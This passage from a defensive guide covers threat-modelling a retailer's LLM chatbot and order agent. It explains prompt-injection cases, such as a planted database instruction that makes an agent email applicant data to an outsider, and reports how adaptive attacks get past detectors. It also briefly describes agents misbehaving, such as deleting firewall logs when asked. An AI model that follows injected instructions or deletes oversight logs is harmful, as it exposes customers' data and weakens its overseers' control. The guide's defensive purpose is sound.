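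Context-minimisation suits cases where the LLM has to explain a result. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The LLM first turns the message into a database query for current offers. The application then deletes the message, and the LLM writes the quote from the query results alone.

### CaMeL and its cost in completed tasks

The dual LLM pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data passed through them. If the refund program also emailed a confirmation to an address found in the courier's comment, the driver could receive the customer's details through a step already in the plan. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds checks on the data.

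As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged LLM in CaMeL writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and attaches a tag, called a capability, to every value. According to *SPA* (2026), the tag records where the value came from and who may receive it. The interpreter also tracks how values depend on one another. Before each tool call, it compares the tags with that tool's policy. The retailer's policy for email could require the recipient's address to come from the customer table, and the interpreter would then reject the driver's address. According to *SPA*, the main weakness is that the guarantee depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

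Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a benchmark in which one agent delegates multi-step professional tasks to four others. Across 112 tasks and five LLMs, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL's planner has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to document each output format in advance. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so the figures do not account for tasks that a policy would have blocked. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL.

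*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five other models and found CaMeL the most effective overall. But on four of the models, CaMeL also reduced completion of harmless tasks more than any other defence. Progent, which restricts tool calls according to the user's request, and ROPE, which checks whether sensitive values come from the user, each reduced completion by at most 7 points, though some of the same researchers developed ROPE.

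CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system of several protected agents can still be unsafe. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent requested data on job applicants from a second agent, then instructed a third to send a summary to a colleague. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator kept this instruction from its own privileged LLM but included it in the request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user and emailed the data to an outsider.

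Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In 949 attack cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The extension lowered performance on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. The retailer would need multi-CaMeL only if it split the order agent's work among several agents.

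Related designs are starting to reach developers' tools. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, an experimental feature of its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of text as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before a tool runs. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a more detailed label that lists who may read the text. Anything derived from two sources *a* and *b* is then open only to people who may read both:

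readers(result) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

Suppose a clerk's LLM assistant reads the fraud procedure, which only staff may read, and a customer's order, which staff and the customer may read, and then drafts a reply to the customer. The software tracks what the LLM has read rather than what it used, so it treats the draft as staff-only and stops the assistant from sending it to the customer, even if the draft contains nothing from the procedure.

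Microsoft lists several limitations. The software treats unlabelled data sources as trusted and public, so forgetting a label removes the protection. Once untrusted text enters the conversation, everything after it normally counts as untrusted too. At the retailer, the customer's first message would be untrusted, so a rule against acting on untrusted text would block every refund. The retailer would have to let the agent act on customers' messages about their own orders and apply the rule to text from anyone else.

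*APPA* (2026) presents a design that helps an agent find another permitted way to finish when a check blocks it. The design scored between 64.2% and 91% on the paper's measure of usefulness, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Google says that CaMeL and the dual LLM pattern partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks the browsing agent's output. Because the critic is an LLM, it can make mistakes that CaMeL's interpreter can't.

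### Detectors and trained resistance

A detector is a classifier that screens text for injected instructions before the LLM reads it. Detectors are much easier to add than CaMeL and often do very well in published tests, but many of those tests use a fixed set of attacks. Ma and colleagues also used an attacking program that revised its injection over six rounds, knowing only whether earlier versions had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's LLM, the success rates changed as follows.

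| Detector or filter | Fixed attack | Adapting attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The adapting attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so all three defences still helped. PIGuard did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the attack's success rate rose only to 4.6%. But PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the completion of harmless tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed text the agent needed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on one small model. Averaged across the defences it tested, the highest success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adapting ones.

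Vague requests make an agent easier to attack. The adapting attack got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list, and 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and its details. An injected task on a to-do list looks like any other task, so a filter has little to detect. For the same reason, an order agent that lets customers ask it to "sort out" an order is harder to protect than one that asks them to choose between a refund and a new delivery.

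Developers also train LLMs to resist injection, and recent models resist it much better than older ones. Published attack success rates still depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The table combines the 949 cases that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran without CaMeL with results from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026).

| Model | Attempts allowed | Successful attacks |
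|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Fixed attacks, with no revision | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Fixed attacks, with no revision | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its provider's other defences | 25 queries | 7.5% (6 of 80) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 queries | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The attacker's full budget | 34% |

The models can't be ranked from the table because the tests used different tasks and attackers. The two rows for Gemini 4 Argon are the most informative, because they show that attacks succeeded more often as the number of attempts increased, even against the most resistant model in that test. The test of Claude models that Willison reported, in which no attempt succeeded, isn't comparable either, because the coding tool had its own automatic checks.

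Trained resistance costs nothing extra if the retailer is choosing a model anyway, and it stops many casual attacks. A detector may be worth adding where false alarms do little harm, such as on newly uploaded manuals that staff already review. Neither is reliable enough to justify giving the agent wider permissions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that recent research has converged on fixed rules outside the model, as in CaMeL, FIDES and Progent.

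### Human approval

Asking a person to confirm each consequential action seems safer than relying on a classifier, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful user may overlook data hidden in an email as non-printing characters. They also consider it impractical for the SQL agent to ask about every data transfer, because each question and each repeated query adds more confirmation requests.

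Approval fatigue means people pay less attention as requests accumulate. Microsoft states that routine approval makes people less vigilant but gives no measurements, and *APPA* makes a similar claim about mandatory approvals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on mental fatigue and on phone privacy notices, which suggests that people stop reading messages they find annoying. The most direct evidence is the Anthropic study in which few of the paid testers refused a dangerous command. This shows that approval often fails, but not that it fails more often after many requests. Fatigue is plausible, but there is less evidence for it in people supervising agents than the confident warnings suggest.

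The retailer can reduce the problem by asking staff to approve fewer refunds. If it receives 400 refund requests a day, checking each for one minute would take nearly seven hours, and most would be routine. If fixed rules handle small refunds that agree with the courier's status code, perhaps 20 requests remain, and staff can spend several minutes on each. The approval screen should show the order, amount and status code directly from the database. If it showed only the LLM's summary, an injected instruction could mislead both the agent and the person checking it.

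Staff should also have an easy way to refuse a request or ask a question about it. Someone should review a sample of the approved requests, because a person who approves every request for a month may have received only good ones or may have stopped checking them.

### Sandboxes for generated code

The order agent doesn't need to run code in customer sessions, so the retailer shouldn't let it. The staff version may need Python to analyse sales or draw charts, but an injected instruction could then make the agent write code that reads the server's files or sends data to an outside address. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws that let attackers run code, across 11 frameworks for building LLM applications.

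Generated code should therefore run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can reach only the files and connections the operator allows. For each question, the retailer can create a new sandbox with no network access, no passwords and fixed limits on memory and time. The application runs the SQL outside the sandbox, copies the results in as a file and takes back only the finished chart or table. It then deletes the sandbox, so nothing left over from one question can affect the next.

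Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such a sandbox does not make an SQL agent less useful, so its main drawback is the engineering work. The sandbox doesn't make the results safe to show, because code that can't contact the internet can still put a customer's address in a chart title. If the sandbox contained a live database connection, hostile code could also use all of that connection's permissions. The sandbox software also needs security updates promptly, because Dehghantanha counts it among the components whose failure undermines the whole system.

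Commands inside the sandbox should be narrow too. The standard `find` command, for example, can run other programs on the files it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest replacing it with a tool that can only search.

### Which patterns are worth their cost in a chatbot without tools

The help chatbot performs the same search for every question, so a planted instruction can't change which tools it uses. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Microsoft advises against using FIDES for agents without privileged tools, because the worst outcome is then a wrong answer. That advice is too lax for a chatbot that gives heater safety distances, but CaMeL wouldn't help there either, because it can't detect a false distance.

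Context-minimisation is more useful. Another case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describes a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets. The LLM finds the relevant parts of the leaflet, and the application displays them word for word. A user can't make this chatbot invent medical advice, although a manipulative question may still cause it to leave out a warning. The help chatbot could do the same for distances, voltages and fuse ratings by showing the staff-checked passage and every warning on that page. The answers would be stiffer, which seems acceptable for the few questions where an error could injure someone. For ordinary questions about returns, customers would probably value conversational answers more than the extra protection.

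Map-reduce is worth using if the chatbot starts to summarise product reviews. A separate LLM call can read each review and mark fixed categories such as "easy to use" or "arrived damaged", and ordinary software can count the marks. A hostile review then counts as one bad review and can't make the chatbot recommend a competitor's kettle. However, the summary misses any complaint that has no category.

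Checking the finished answer also helps. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine combinations of defences with more than 20,000 attacks that adapted to the chatbot's replies. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can easily recognise a password or an unapproved link, but it would have more trouble recognising a staff procedure that the LLM had reworded. Staff procedures therefore still have to stay out of the customer index.

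## Choosing controls by the consequences of compromise

The retailer now has more possible controls than its team can build in a month, so it has to decide which come first. The permissions that determine the damage are a steadier basis for ranking controls than the number of attacks each one stops, because permissions stay the same however an attacker words an instruction. Attack success rates change with the model, the attacker and the number of attempts.

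### A procedure for ranking outcomes

The rating scale comes from *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers three kinds of loss. A loss of confidentiality means that someone sees data without permission, a loss of integrity means that someone changes or destroys it, and a loss of availability means that people can't use it when they need to. Federal agencies rate the possible harm from each as low, moderate or high. The compliance company Secureframe summarises low as a limited adverse effect, moderate as a serious one, and high as a severe or catastrophic one, such as a death or a major financial loss.

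A companion standard, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the highest of its three ratings, which *Selecting security control baselines* calls the "high water mark". NIST then sets a baseline of controls for each level. This is too coarse for the retailer, because the order agent as a whole rates high and every control on its list would look equally urgent. The retailer should therefore rate each outcome separately:

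1. Assume an attacker controls everything the LLM outputs, and list the outcomes its permissions allow. The blast-radius tables already contain most of them.
2. Rate each outcome for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and keep the highest rating.
3. Within each level, move up the outcomes that nobody can undo or that staff would notice late.
4. Starting at the top, choose a control that prevents or limits the outcome whatever the LLM outputs. If two controls do this equally well, take the cheaper one.
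5. Rate the outcome again with the control in place, and record what risk remains and who accepts it.

FIPS 199 has no equivalent of step 3, but *RA-2 Security Categorization*, a control in NIST's catalogue, lets organisations subdivide the levels for a finer ranking. The time to detection matters because actions are often reversible only for a limited time. The retailer can reverse a cancellation only within one hour, so one that staff notice the next day is permanent.

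The table applies steps 1 to 3 to both systems as the retailer first built them. The ratings are judgements, so two people should make them separately and then compare them.

| Outcome | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Can the retailer undo it? | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Help chatbot** | | | | | |
| Gives a false safety distance | Low | High | Low | Not an injury | Weeks |
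| Reveals the fraud procedure | Moderate | Low | Low | No | Months |
| Sends a conversation to an outside server | Moderate | Low | Low | No | Perhaps never |
| Gives a wrong returns deadline | Low | Low | Low | Yes, by honouring it | Days |
| Stops answering | Low | Low | Low | Yes | Minutes |
| **Order agent** | | | | | |
| Reveals many customers' records | High | Low | Low | No | Weeks |
| Overwrites or deletes every row | Low | High | High | Only from a backup | Minutes |
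| Refunds thousands of past payments | Low | High | Low | Partly | A day |
| Sends parcels to new addresses | Low | Moderate | Low | Until they leave | Days |
| Slows the live database | Low | Low | Moderate | Yes | Minutes |

Disclosure ranks above deletion for the order agent because a good backup can reverse a deletion. If the retailer has no backup beyond the agent's reach, deletion is as permanent as disclosure, and the two should share the top rank.

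### Likelihood matrices and OWASP's scoring system

Many companies instead rank risks with a matrix, scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. If the retailer considers a mass disclosure very unlikely but disastrous, the disclosure scores 1 × 5 = 5. A wrong returns deadline, which is common but minor, scores 5 × 1 = 5. The two risks rank equally, although the disclosure might put the retailer out of business. The scores only show order, so an impact of 5 may be thousands of times worse than an impact of 1, and multiplying the scores hides this.

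The likelihood score is also hard to justify for an attack. A team may give mass disclosure a 1 simply because nobody has tried it yet. The matrix works better for ordinary errors, since the retailer can count wrong answers in a sample of its logs and expect a similar number next month.

OWASP (2026) has published a scoring system made for agents, called AIVSS, currently at version 0.8. It starts from CVSS, a widely used scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws, and raises the score according to what the agent can do:

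score = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

- *B* is the CVSS score of the flaw itself.
- *F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps memories between sessions.
- *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if the exploit is only theoretical.
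- *M* is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the document store of a public relations agent, which then leaks internal data. With *B* = 5.8, *F* = 7.5, *T* = 0.97 and no protections, the score is 5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 8.9. This is at the top of OWASP's high band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9, and scores from 9.0 are critical.

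The help chatbot would score much lower for the same flaw. It takes no actions and has only a search tool, so *F* is about 2, with half a point each for its use of ordinary language, variable answers, partial logs and memory within a session. The score falls to 5.8 + 4.2 × 0.2 × 0.97, or about 6.6, which is medium. The formula lowers the score because the chatbot doesn't act, but the customer acts on its answer, and a false distance in a heater manual could start a fire. In a proper assessment *B* would also change, though *F* would still understate this danger.

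OWASP's advice on interpreting the scores is more useful than the scores. In another example, an attacker gradually manipulates a long-running assistant into giving inaccurate results. The flaw alone rates 2.1, but the agent's memory and independence raise the score to 7.1. OWASP concludes that when most of a score comes from the agent's abilities, a team should restrict those abilities instead of concentrating on the flaw. The order agent's abilities need restricting too.

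AIVSS separates risks poorly when used to rank them. OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat scores within one severity band as equal. Seven of its ten worked examples are critical and the other three are high, so most of them are tied. None of the ten factors covers reversibility or the number of records at stake. Strong protections reduce any score by a third, which lowers the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, or medium. OWASP says its designers agreed on that reduction provisionally and plans to adjust it as companies report results. AIVSS may help a large company compare dozens of agents, but the retailer has only two systems and will learn more from its table of outcomes.

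### Why limiting the damage can beat stopping attacks

Suppose an attacker gets instructions into the sessions of 100 customers, for instance through comments on their deliveries. Each attempt has a 5% chance of taking over the order agent. The retailer can add only one of two controls this month. A detector would cut the success rate to 0.5%. A database rule would leave it at 5% but restrict each session to the logged-in customer's records.

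If *n* attempts each succeed with probability *p*, independently of one another, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Control | Success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 | Customer records within reach of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 99.4% | 2,000,000 |
| Detector | 0.5% | 39.4% | 2,000,000 |
| One customer per session | 5% | 99.4% | 1 |
| Both | 0.5% | 39.4% | 1 |

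With the detector alone, the retailer still has a 39.4% chance of a breach that exposes all 2,000,000 records. With the session limit alone, a breach is almost certain, but the attacker can expect to get only about five customers' records (100 × 0.05 = 5). To match that expected loss without a session limit, a detector would have to reduce the success rate to about 1 in 40 million (100 × 2,000,000 / 40,000,000 = 5).

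The gap widens with more attempts. After 1,000 attempts with the detector, the chance of at least one breach is 99.3%, while the session limit leaves about 50 records exposed.

The 5% and 0.5% are invented, and the calculation also assumes, among other things, that attempts are independent. Real attempts may share the same weakness. If one wording either works in every session or fails in every session, the chance of a breach is 5% without the detector and 0.5% with it, which is a much better result for the detector. The expected loss with the detector is still 0.5% of 2,000,000, or 10,000 records, compared with 5% of 100, or five records, under the session limit. The odds under either control would change if attackers learned from their failures or if alarms stopped them early.

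The calculation also assumes that a single success exposes every record, but an LLM can't output 2,000,000 records in one reply. If each success yields 500 records, the detector leaves an expected loss of 0.5 × 500 = 250 records, still 50 times as many as with the session limit. The detector does better only when each success yields fewer than ten records.

The least certain assumption is that the session limit works every time. A view that runs with its owner's permissions could expose the whole table again, and the attacker would then succeed 5% of the time instead of 0.5%. The retailer should test the limit before relying on it, and add the detector later if false alarms don't cost too much.

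Finally, the calculation treats all records as equally harmful to lose. One leaked address could lead to the death of a customer who is hiding from a violent partner. The retailer could let such customers exclude their orders from the data the agent can access, so that protecting those orders doesn't depend on the detector or the odds.

The false heater distance is different because each wrong answer already reaches only one customer, and a single wrong answer is enough to cause a fire. The retailer can limit how many products a supplier can give false information about, but it also has to make false answers rare, so a control on accuracy comes first on the chatbot's list.

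### The order agent's controls

| Place | Control | Reason for its place | Remaining risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The database shows each session only one customer's orders | Nobody can undo a mass disclosure | Someone with a stolen login sees that customer's orders | The director responsible for customer data |
| 2 | The agent changes data only through fixed procedures and can't delete anything | One statement could overwrite every row | A hijacked session cancels the customer's unpacked orders | Head of operations |
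| 3 | Backups that neither the agent nor the live system can erase | Other programs and staff can still delete data | Loss of changes made since the last backup | Head of IT |
| 4 | Refund limits and a one-hour delay | Thousands of refunds would be costly but partly recoverable | Up to £5,000 a day in false refunds | Finance director |
| 5 | The LLM chooses from fixed actions and never reads notes or comments | Earlier controls limit the damage to one customer, and this prevents much of the rest | A customer lies, or an unusual request has to wait for staff | Head of customer service |
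| 6 | A read-only copy for queries, with time and query limits | A slow database recovers within minutes | Slow replies from the agent | Head of IT |
| 7 | A model trained to resist injection, and possibly a detector | These make attacks rarer but don't limit the damage | Whatever the first six controls still allow | Head of IT |

The order of the list determines what the retailer protects first when time is short, but quick tasks can be done earlier. Removing the right to delete rows takes a few minutes, so it shouldn't wait a week while developers build the identity check. The agent shouldn't go live until at least the first four controls work, because each addresses an outcome rated high.

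Fixed actions come fifth because they mainly protect honest customers whose sessions include a hostile note. If the retailer introduced them first and left the old account in place, a single programming error could still expose the whole database. However, fixed actions may be the quickest way to build a simple agent, since the LLM doesn't write any SQL. A team starting from scratch could reasonably build the first, second and fifth controls together.

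A figure such as £5,000 a day makes it easier to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If an attacker reached the limit every day of a three-day weekend and nobody answered the alarm, the loss would be £15,000. The finance director can compare this with the cost of staff on weekend duty. OWASP makes a system's owners and business stakeholders responsible for defining acceptable risk. David C says risk owners need to know that no product will remove the risk, so the record they sign shouldn't describe injection as solved.

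Customers bear most of the harm from a disclosure but have no say in whether to accept that risk. A director should therefore make the decision, rather than the team that wants to launch the agent.

### The help chatbot's controls

| Place | Control | Reason for its place | Remaining risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff-checked figures for distances, voltages and fuse ratings, and no answer without one | A false figure could kill someone | The safety certificate is wrong, or staff overlooked a fact | Head of product safety |
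| 2 | Staff review of changed lines in manuals, and removal of a bad manual in one step | Manuals contain safety advice that has no figure to check | A supplier confirms a false statement | Head of purchasing |
| 3 | Staff procedures in an index that the customer chatbot can't open | Nobody can take back a disclosed procedure | Someone saves a procedure in the public folder | Head of fraud prevention |
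| 4 | No outside images and only approved links | The theft of a conversation may never come to light | Private text in the reply itself | Head of IT |
| 5 | Deletion of old conversations | A thief could otherwise copy years of them | Theft of recent conversations | The director responsible for customer data |
| 6 | Limits on questions and LLM spending | An outage is brief and customers can telephone | The chatbot closes for the rest of the day | Head of customer service |
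| 7 | Review dates on help pages, and policies that override manuals | The retailer can honour a wrong deadline | The cost of honouring it | Head of customer service |
| 8 | An injection detector on new manuals | It misses false facts and some instructions | Instructions that get past it | Head of IT |

The third control takes an afternoon, so it may well be the first to go live. It ranks below the two controls on manuals because a leaked fraud procedure costs money, while a false safety distance may injure someone. The leak is even less serious if the fraud team can change its procedure quickly.

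The ranking could easily be wrong about the seventh control. A single wrong deadline does little harm, but the chatbot can repeat it for weeks. If an out-of-date page causes 40 wrong answers a day and each costs the retailer £12 in staff time and goodwill, the total is £480 a day, or £175,200 over a year. A procedure that rates each answer separately would leave out this total. The same mistake may explain why the practitioners who voted on OWASP's list for LLM applications ranked misinformation so low.

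The objection that ranking by consequence neglects frequent small harms is therefore correct when a team rates single events. The team can fix this by rating a recurring error by its total harm until someone would notice and correct it, or over a year if nobody is checking for it. At £175,200 a year, the wrong deadlines rise from low to moderate, which moves the seventh control ahead of the spending limits. That control arguably moves ahead of deleting old conversations too, because the retailer is already losing this money and may never have its logs stolen.

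Multiplying likelihood by impact is reasonable here because both numbers come from records. The same calculation is much less informative for a rare attack. If a mass disclosure would cost £20,000,000 and the retailer guesses a 1% chance each year, the expected loss is £200,000 a year, close to the £175,200 for the wrong deadlines. But the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even if the guess is right, the retailer could pay £175,200 every year and stay in business but might not survive losing £20,000,000 in one year.

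### How different data changes the order

Suppose another company builds the same kind of chatbot to search 3,000 employees' personnel files, and a hospital builds one that lets doctors and nurses search patients' records. Both could use the same software as the retailer, but the controls' order of priority would change. The table ranks five of the controls above for each organisation.

| Control | Retailer's help pages | Personnel files | Patients' records |
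|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts, shown word for word | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Review of new and changed documents | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Access limits at retrieval | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Blocking outside images and links | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Deleting old conversations | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A personnel file may contain a medical condition, a salary or a complaint about a manager, so the confidentiality rating rises to high. Two indexes are no longer enough, because nearly every employee is allowed to read a different set of files, so the filter has to check each person's permissions. Blocking images becomes the second control because a job applicant's CV can carry hidden instructions into a chatbot that also searches private files. A wrong answer about holiday entitlement, by contrast, is usually easy to correct.

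For patients' records, confidentiality rates high, and so does integrity, because a missed allergy can be fatal. Access limits still come first, because a doctor can check an answer against the record but nobody can take back a diagnosis that a stranger has seen. This assumes that doctors do check. If patients asked the chatbot about their own doses, checked facts would come first, as they do for the retailer's heaters. The hospital also has more reason than the retailer to worry about membership inference.

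An agent can have a short list too. Suppose the retailer builds one that only reads the stock levels already shown on its website. There is nothing confidential to protect and nothing the agent can change. The worst outcome is a slow database, which rates moderate if the agent shares a server with the checkout and low if it uses a separate copy. The list shrinks to three controls:

1. An account that can read only the stock table. Without this limit, the agent is still a danger to every other table in the database.
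2. A separate copy with time and query limits, so that an enormous query can't slow the checkout.
3. A check that the copy is up to date, because a customer may make a trip to a shop for a kettle that sold out an hour ago.

The identity check, fixed procedures, refund limits and human approval are no longer needed. The LLM can even write its own SQL, since an injected query could reach only public figures. The head of customer service can accept the remaining risk without involving a director.

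### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with the US agencies CISA and the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

| Category | What can go wrong | Scenario |
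|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's access |
| Design and configuration | An insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only at the start | A support agent keeps using old permission decisions, and an attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
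| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended or harmful way | An insider asks an agent that installs security updates to clean up the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them |
| Structural | A failure spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents keep passing a task around, accept one another's false outputs and choose a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one was at fault |

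The categories describe causes, so they help a team find threats but not rank them. A leaked customer table is equally harmful whether excessive permissions or a bad configuration caused the leak. At the retailer, structural risks are less of a concern because the order agent works alone. The agent's original account is a clear example of a privilege risk.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend starting small and extending an agent's access in stages as evidence accumulates. Organisations should classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval where an error would have serious consequences. The designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Until testing methods and standards mature, the agencies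 want organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

This agrees with the ranking procedure on most points, although the agencies include likelihood in the classification itself. The document is less useful for deciding which controls to build first, because it lists more than 100 recommended practices by stage of development and use, without ranking them or giving measurements of how well they work. Some of the practices also rely on more LLMs. For example, the agencies suggest that several agents approve actions of moderate importance. If those agents all read the same hostile comment, it may mislead all of them, whereas a £50 limit in the database will still hold.

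### Whether the method rules out useful agents

The advice to keep to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, taken literally, rules out the order agent, which reads home addresses and pays out money. A critic could object that ranking by consequence would also rule it out, because almost any useful agent can do something harmful if an attacker controls it, and a team that always imagines the worst will never build one.

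The team rates the outcomes again after adding the controls. An agent that sees one customer's orders and can refund £50 is far less dangerous than one with access to the whole payment table, even if both use the same LLM. The limited agent can still do most of the routine work, such as finding a parcel, cancelling an order before packing or refunding a broken cup. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which suggests they expect agents to take some of these actions. Still, they use the term "low-risk", and someone could reasonably argue that a system holding addresses doesn't qualify, so the retailer should write down why it thinks the limited agent is low-risk.

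Granting the agent's powers in stages also answers part of the objection. The retailer could let the agent look up orders in the first month, cancel them in the second and issue refunds in the third, provided it finds no failure of the earlier limits in tests and logs. If a limit fails, the retailer can remove the newest power without closing the whole service. Until the agent can issue refunds, staff have to handle them, but the retailer can measure that cost and has no comparable figure for the risk of granting every power at once.

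This process rules out some useful agents. Suppose the fraud team wants an agent that searches all 2,000,000 customers' payments for suspicious patterns. A limit of one customer per session would make the search impossible, so the worst outcome remains severe and irreversible. The retailer could give the agent a copy of the records that replaces names with random codes and leaves out addresses and any text customers wrote. If the search still works on that copy, the agent is probably worth building. If it needs the full records, an analyst can write the query and ordinary software can run it every night.

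### When to withhold access

David C cites a simple test from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A friend who sends a customer a gift can write an order note but isn't allowed to cancel the customer's other orders, so a session that reads the note shouldn't be able to cancel them either. If the task can't be done under that restriction, the retailer has to remove the note or withhold the power to cancel.

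Withholding access is the right decision when the worst outcome is severe and irreversible, and every control that would limit it also prevents the agent from doing its job. It is also right when staff would notice a mistake too late to reverse it. Human approval can make access acceptable in some of these cases, but only if the approver sees the real data and has time to examine it.

Other powers are easy to refuse because the order agent doesn't need them. It shouldn't be able to raise its own refund limit, create accounts, restore the database or delete logs. The joint guidance likewise recommends barring agents from changing their own privileges and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The order agent shouldn't have access to card details either, since the payment company can send a refund without the agent seeing them.

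The person responsible may also refuse to accept the remaining risk. If the finance director won't accept a possible loss of £5,000 a day, the retailer can lower the limit. If no limit is both acceptable to the director and high enough to be useful, staff should keep issuing the refunds.

An LLM may add nothing to the task. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value. Most customers who want to cancel an order could do so from a page that lists their open orders with a cancel button beside each one. An LLM could misunderstand their request or follow instructions in an order note, and the page removes both risks. The retailer could keep the agent for customers whose problem the page can't solve.

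## Testing the controls and revising the threat model

The retailer has to try the attacks on its own systems to answer Shostack's fourth question, whether the team did a good job. The team turns each outcome it ranked into a test and writes down the pass condition before running it. The condition should be precise enough for a program to check, such as "After the session, no order except number 501 has changed" rather than "The agent resists prompt injection". The program should check the orders table rather than the agent's reply, because an LLM can write that it refused a refund after requesting one.

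Controls in ordinary software and the behaviour of the LLM need different tests. A database permission gives the same result each time, so a few well-chosen requests can test it. An LLM may ignore an injected instruction on one attempt and follow it on the next, so the team can only estimate how often it fails.

### Replacing the LLM with a script

Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The team can test under this assumption by replacing the LLM with a short script that outputs forbidden requests, while keeping the application, accounts and database as they are in live use. Testers don't have to find a prompt that makes a model produce these requests, and the result still holds when the retailer changes models.

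In this test, customer A owns order 501 and a stranger owns order 902. Neither order has had a refund.

```python
def test_refund_on_strangers_order():
    run_session(login="customer_a",
                llm=script(refund(order=902, amount=20)))  # 1
    assert refunded(902) == 0                              # 2

    run_session(login="customer_a",
                llm=script(refund(order=501, amount=20)))  # 3
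    assert refunded(501) == 20                             # 4
```

1. The script requests a refund on the stranger's order during customer A's session.
2. The test passes this point only if the orders table shows no refund on that order.
3. The script requests the same refund on customer A's own order.
4. This refund has to succeed. Otherwise the test would also pass if the refund function were broken and rejected everything.

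The same method covers the order agent's other limits.

| What the script does in customer A's session | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Asks for every row of the orders table | Only customer A's orders come back |
| Changes the session setting to another customer's number and asks again | No rows come back |
| Asks for the order note column | The database refuses |
| Tries to delete an order and to change an address directly | The database refuses both, and the tables are unchanged |
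| Sends two refund requests at once for the last £50 of an order | Exactly one enters the queue |
| Raises its own time limit, then runs an enormous query | The separate program cancels the query within ten seconds, and the checkout is no slower |

The script can run the enormous query without access to any customer's data by having Postgres generate 2,000,000 numbers and pair them with 2,000,000 others. The team should check the database's list of running queries to confirm that the query has stopped, because an application can time out while the database keeps working. For the staff version of the agent, the test needs full-size tables, because 100 test customers make only 4,950 pairs and a query comparing them all finishes at once.

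Instructions in an order note need a different check, because the agent for customers should never read notes. The team puts an unusual code word in a note, runs a session about that order and checks that the code word doesn't appear in anything the application sent to the LLM.

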